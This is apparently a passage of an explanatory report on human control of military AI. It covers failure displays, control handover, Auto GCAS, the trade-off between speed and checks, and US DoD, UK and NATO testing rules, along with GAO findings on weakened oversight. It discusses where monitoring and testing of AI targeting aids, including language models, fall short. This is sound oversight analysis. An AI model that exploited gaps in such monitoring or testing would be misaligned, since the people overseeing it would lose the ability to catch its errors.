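One tactical display plotted changes in a track's altitude so that operators could quickly see whether an aircraft was climbing. Another panel listed evidence for and against the view that the track was a threat. Smarr, Davis and colleagues report in *Design Considerations for Augmented Reality Supported Tactical Decision Making Systems* that the display improved officers' situation awareness and reduced their workload. They propose an updated version for headsets that show information over the wearer's view. It would rank alerts in five levels of urgency and require the wearer to acknowledge those in the top two. They have not yet tested this version, and the required acknowledgments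 would themselves interrupt the wearer.

TADMUS researchers also developed stress exposure training. Trainees first learn how stress affects attention, then practise skills in calm conditions, and finally use them under gradually increasing noise and time pressure. In 1996, Saunders and colleagues pooled 37 studies of closely related training and found that it reduced anxiety and improved performance. In 2001, Driskell, Johnston and Salas found that the benefit carried over to a source of stress that trainees hadn't practised with. That is encouraging because instructors can't reproduce real combat, but trainees faced the new stress in the safety of a laboratory.

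In other TADMUS work, researchers trained naval teams to pass on information before anyone asked for it. Entin and Serfaty reported in 1999 that trained teams performed better in simulated air defence, including under high stress. Such training addresses the lack of "forceful backup" that investigators later found on Gettysburg.

Crews also need to experience the software failing. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that people who had seen an aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly. Participants still didn't check everything they should have, and there were only 24 of them. Just hearing about possible errors didn't help Skitka's students, and neither kind of training can make up for lost sleep.

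### How the software should fail

When software loses data, it should show the loss where people are already looking. Sasangohar's redesigned map had a box for each communication link. If a link failed, its box turned red and displayed "Link Down" and a timer. A commander can then see that the map may be missing activity on the battlefield, and how long the gap has lasted.

When equipment fails briefly and repeatedly, as Gettysburg's identification equipment did, a running count that stays on the screen through a watch change would be harder to miss than a separate alarm for each failure. The alarms would soon become a nuisance, and the crew might clear each one and forget it.

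The software should also stop doing whatever the missing data made safe. These examples apply both rules to failures described earlier:

| Failure | What the screen should show | What the software should stop doing |
|---|---|---|
| Position updates stop | Age of the last position | Sending that position to a weapon as current |
| Identification equipment fails | "Out of order" and the number of recent failures | Treating a missing reply as a sign of an enemy |
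| Tracks exceed computing capacity | Which tracks have no recent update | Moving their symbols as if it were still tracking them |
| A summary replaces a language model's earlier input | A notice, with a link to the original | Drafting a target report without rechecking the original |

The software can either stay in its last safe state or hand control to a person. For a planned strike on a building, staying in that state usually means that nobody fires. In air defence, not firing may let a missile through. Designers therefore have to choose the default for each task, and crews need to know it beforehand. One option for Patriot would be to leave automatic mode whenever its identification equipment fails, but an enemy who learned of the rule could jam the equipment to slow the battery just before an attack.

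Handing over control takes longer than designers may expect. In a 2017 driving-simulator study, Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control from an automated car when there was no emergency. Working out whether a track is hostile is harder than taking the wheel. A Patriot operator who gets control back with 15 seconds left may be legally in charge without having time to understand the situation. The software should hand over control while the operator still has time to decide, or follow a default that commanders have approved in advance.

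### When automation should take over

Sometimes the operator can't take control at all. Fighter pilots can black out in hard turns, and the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) was built for such cases. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot is almost out of time to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control. In 2016 it rescued a student pilot who had passed out over Arizona and whose F-16 was diving at more than 600 knots. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots since it entered service in 2014.

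The system's designers gave first priority to doing no harm, second to staying out of the pilot's way, and third to avoiding the ground. It therefore acts only at the last moment, and a conscious pilot can override it.

Auto GCAS shows that automation can be safer than a person whose attention has failed completely, but its task is unusually simple. It doesn't have to identify a disguised target, and almost every pilot wants to avoid hitting the ground. Climbing is nearly always the right response, and an unnecessary climb usually does little damage. Engineers can also test the system against known terrain thousands of times.

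Software that chooses targets has none of these advantages. An enemy can hide or pose as a civilian, the legal status of a building depends on how people are using it, and a mistaken strike can't be undone. The software also has no action that is almost always safe, as pulling up is for Auto GCAS. If a Patriot crew is incapacitated, firing may kill a friendly pilot and holding fire may kill the people the battery is protecting. The success of Auto GCAS supports automatic protection where a safe action exists, such as steering a drone away from a hillside. It provides little evidence about whether the same drone should select a target when its operator stops responding.

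### Would slower decisions save lives?

Most of these measures take time or people, and experts disagree over whether armed forces can spare them. Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds, who advised the International Committee of the Red Cross, argued in 2023 that a faster tempo often puts civilians at greater risk. They pointed to "tactical patience", or deliberately waiting before a strike, as a way to reduce that risk. Shukla makes a similar case for a pause before the Tornado shootdown.

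Those who favour speed often cite John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who argued that the side that observes and acts faster leaves its opponent responding to a situation that no longer exists. A launcher that escapes during a delay can fire again, and soldiers under attack may die while a reviewer opens another image. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had seen the jet but didn't defend the ship in time. Less than 14 months later, in the same waters, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for an attacking fighter.

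An additional check catches more errors but gives real targets time to escape. Suppose a cell reviews 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and the check would catch 20 more errors. If 5% of the 950 real targets escape during the delay, the cell loses about 48. The check is then worthwhile if a wrong strike is more than about 2.4 times as bad as an escaped target. If the targets can't move, almost none escape, and the check is worth doing even if it catches very few errors.

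The answer therefore depends heavily on the target and on who sets the pace. In air defence, the attacker sets the pace, and the delay from extra checks can get defenders killed. In a planned strike on a building, the attacking force usually chooses the time. It may have military reasons to hit many buildings at once, as US forces did on the first day of the war with Iran, but it can review the targets weeks earlier. A careful check of the Minab site before the war would not have slowed the campaign.

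Supporters of Maven can fairly reply that faster software leaves people more time to check. The planner in Sankar's example could spend some of the time saved looking at recent images of each site. Commanders decide whether that happens, and they can also use the time to strike more targets or do the same work with fewer people.

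## Do armed forces require such tests, and do they carry them out?

The US Defense Department (DoD), which now also uses the name Department of War, requires tests of how people and AI work together. Its rules are most demanding for weapons and least specific for software that only gives advice. A drone that picks its own targets comes under a weapons directive, a testing manual and a set of general principles. A language model that drafts a target report comes mainly under the principles, although a mistake in the report could lead to the same kind of strike.

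### The weapons directive

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (DoD, 2023), sets the rules for autonomous weapons and for semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Developers must design both so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

Tests must give enough confidence that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. If the weapon can't finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must stop or get more input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's interface easily. After a change to the weapon, including one resulting from machine learning, testers must check again that it is safe and works as intended.

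These duties deal with retesting and some degraded conditions, but they set no limit on workload. An operator could understand a display and still have too many tracks to watch. "Appropriate levels" also has no formal definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the term was deliberately vague because the right amount of human judgement depends on the situation. This vagueness is reasonable for a rule that covers systems from missile defence to armed drones, but it leaves testers without a pass mark, such as a maximum share of wrong targets that operators may fail to stop.

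Senior officials must also review and approve some autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that, as of 2019, the Pentagon had not required this review for any weapon. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions, or officials had granted waivers, which the directive allows for urgent military need. Weapons may still have been tested, because ordinary testing is a separate requirement. The directive generally exempts human-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden attack. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would therefore not normally need the review, even though its crew has little time to use its veto.

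In June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was about 3 September, but no public report of a new version seems to have appeared. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or updated the directive without publishing it, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can rely on.

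Just Security describes a case that an update could address. A drone swarm sets off to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before it arrives. The 2023 text doesn't make clear whether the swarm may hunt for individual tanks. If it may, the commander's approval is based on information that is 20 minutes old.

### The testing manual

Manual 5000.101 (DoD, 2024) covers operational testing, which examines how well a system works in realistic military use. The manual applies to AI-enabled systems in general, so it should include software such as Maven's vision models. The table shows its main requirements on the subjects discussed here.

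| Subject | What testers or programme managers must do | What the manual leaves to them |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Evaluate whether users can predict the system's actions, and recognise and react to unexpected ones | How many errors to plant and how many users may miss |
| Workload | Use methods that include cognitive and physiological assessments of operators | How much work is too much for one person |
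| Degraded conditions | Use simulation to explore failures and degraded states safely | Which feeds to cut, and for how long |
| Retesting | Monitor the system after release and set criteria that trigger new tests | What those criteria are |

The manual also lists workload among its measures of human-machine integration, but defines it there as how much work the system can handle. A tester could meet that requirement by showing that the software processes 10,000 images an hour, without finding out how many results an analyst can check. The manual doesn't mention fatigue, interruptions or time pressure on operators. Testers can still study all three, and a more general manual, 5000.100, adds further measures. But a programme manager short of money could argue that 5000.101 doesn't require such tests.

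Its rules on data are stricter. Testers must keep a set of cases that developers never see, which makes it harder for a company to tune its software to the test. These cases must include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs. Testers must also support ways to return a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode if it starts to perform badly.

Other rules cover who takes part in tests. US law defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions, meant to show how well equipment works for typical military users. The DASH events used serving operators, but their organisers did not design them as operational tests. In a collection of rules on human-systems testing, DoD (2023) also requires cybersecurity tests to include representative users and a realistic environment. Testers could use such a test to cut a data feed and see whether the operators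 notice, although the rule doesn't specifically require that.

The manual's largest gap is that it excludes generative AI, which includes language models, until testing procedures for it mature. It nonetheless lists hallucinations among the problems that test plans must account for. Instruction 5000.98, the broader rule on operational testing, should still apply to language models that DoD buys through its normal acquisition system, but testers have no required procedures written for them.

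DoD does offer advice, such as its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, explains that instructions and manuals set out what DoD requires, while guidebooks explain how to do it. A team that ignores a guidebook may therefore test poorly without breaking a rule.

### Software that only advises

The table applies the main US rules to three kinds of software, on a plain reading of their scope.

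| Software | Directive 3000.09 | Manual 5000.101 | Responsible AI tenets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that selects its own targets by learned image recognition | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maven's vision models | No | Yes | Yes |
| Language model that drafts target reports | No | No | Yes |

The tenets are six general principles from a 2021 Pentagon memo, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. They apply to the widest range of software but are the easiest to ignore. Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of them, says in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that they are "a memo" and "not a department instruction".

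The military's doctrine on choosing targets matters more directly to Maven's users. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, the military revised this doctrine in April 2026 but didn't publish it. In the new version, the military envisages systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but the doctrine doesn't include them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the Department's AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own.

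If the military adopted the doctrine's approach, a distracted analyst could let a wrong strike go ahead by doing nothing, as a Patriot crew can in automatic mode.

A House defence bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that supports target development or recommends engagements, according to Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). That would bring decision-support systems under firmer rules, but the bill had not become law by the autumn of 2026.

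The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, was published in November 2024 and covers AI across defence, including software that only advises. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. The directive builds on ethical principles from 2022, under which the ministry must keep reviewing and testing a system's reliability, particularly when the system learns or moves to a new setting. NATO's principles, agreed in 2021, similarly call for testing throughout a system's life, within clearly defined uses. Both sets of principles are broader than Directive 3000.09, but neither limits an operator's workload or how many errors a reviewer may miss.

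### Fewer people to oversee the tests

The US armed services have their own agencies for operational tests. A separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the tests of programmes on a special list. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any functions the law didn't require.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The oversight list also shrank, for several reasons, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. In January 2026 the office had nearly four programmes per authorised civilian post, up from about three before the cuts.

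This ratio leaves out military staff and doesn't measure expertise. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know well. The office also had trouble getting test data for about two months after work stopped on a support contract.

Staff warned that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented operational shortfalls. They also feared that the services would use the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route, to avoid some tests. The staff had a reason to stress the danger, because their office had just lost half its posts, but GAO reached a similar conclusion about the loss of capacity. The cuts are evidence of weaker oversight, but they don't show that the services stopped testing any particular weapon.

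### The October 2026 report on responsible AI

GAO looked at AI policy more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 14 October. DoD had reported 378 uses of AI by February. The division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in DoD's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council meant to help different parts of the Department solve problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

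GAO also surveyed officials about ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Six said their teams had identified risks in using their project in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor theirs continuously after release. Some projects were at an early stage, so their officials may not have planned that far ahead. The ten selected projects can't represent all 378. Still, monitoring is the main way to discover that an update has made reviewers miss more errors, and building it in before release is easier than adding it later.

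ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that DoD accepted GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. But officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while their office was being reorganised.

### The case for fielding sooner

DoD's January 2026 AI strategy makes speed a priority. GAO reports that it set new timelines for AI development and directed the Department to measure how new tools affect its missions. Hegseth argues that Ukraine shows the need for a system built to adapt, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. He wants operators, engineers and entrepreneurs to work together to improve equipment quickly. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, says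 that the office's move into the research and engineering department lets it deliver faster.

Hegseth applied this thinking to approvals in a memo on defences against drones, which he signed on 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a system. Officials can grant interim approval when tests point to low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued a corrected copy in November.

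Delay can kill, as it did at Dhahran, where the correction to Patriot's clock arrived late. Faster delivery and better use of the Israeli field data might have saved lives there, but a longer test might have done so too.

Officials can reasonably reuse an earlier safety review to judge whether a launcher might explode while its crew is handling it. Reusing one to judge how well people catch the software's errors is riskier, because that can change with a new crew, a faster pace or a different model. Under a rule like the memo's, a lot would depend on whether officials treated those as material changes. The memo covers only counter-drone systems, so it doesn't settle this for Maven.

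Learning in use works best when operators soon find out whether they were right. A crew that fires at an attacking drone usually knows within seconds whether it hit. An analyst who approves a building as a target rarely gets such feedback, and any lesson comes after people have died. The Department's argument is therefore much stronger for drone defence than for planned strikes.

Some supporters of testing say it does not conflict with fielding AI quickly. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". He argues that good tests help operators learn a system's strengths and limits. Even a tool that is fielded quickly is of little use if crews distrust it or trust it in the wrong situations.

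### Does approval amount to control?

In September 2026, witnesses argued before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, that a person's approval may not be enough. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". According to Military Times, she questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation and step in before it caused harm. She wants tests to include realistic time pressure and to check whether operators can interrupt the system.

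The commission opened with a story from Iraq in 2004. Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader, saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had direct evidence and could check it himself, but an analyst reading a machine's one-page summary may not be able to. The story involves no AI, and one good decision doesn't show how often soldiers get such decisions right.

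One witness, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, noted that AI can also help verify intelligence and detect changes in images. Another, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought policymakers should worry less about how autonomous a system is than about how it fails and whether anyone can audit its decisions. That approach would put Maven under as much scrutiny as a drone, even though a person approves Maven's recommendations.

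In the published account of the hearing, no witness gave a measured rate at which operators miss errors. The hearing therefore can't show how often human control fails, but it supports the case for testing that control.

### Untested or unpublished?

Armed forces have good reason to keep some test results secret. An enemy who learned that reviewers miss most errors in fog, or after a data link drops, would know when to attack. The lack of public results for Maven's reviewers is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tested them, and equally weak evidence that they passed.

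In some cases, the public record shows which explanation is right. The Pentagon's investigation of the Minab strike exists but is unpublished. According to the Pentagon, the senior reviews of autonomous weapons had not taken place by 2019. The testing manual does not require such tests for language models, but DoD may have tested the language models in Maven under other rules or on its own initiative.

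Records from actual strikes could show how well the checks work in war, if anyone collects them. At the hearing, Feldstein asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Military Times reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that funding had ended for a platform to manage data on civilian harm, and that the Department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on the problem. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. The law doesn't specifically require that now, so even a complete list of mistaken strikes might not show which ones began with a machine's recommendation.
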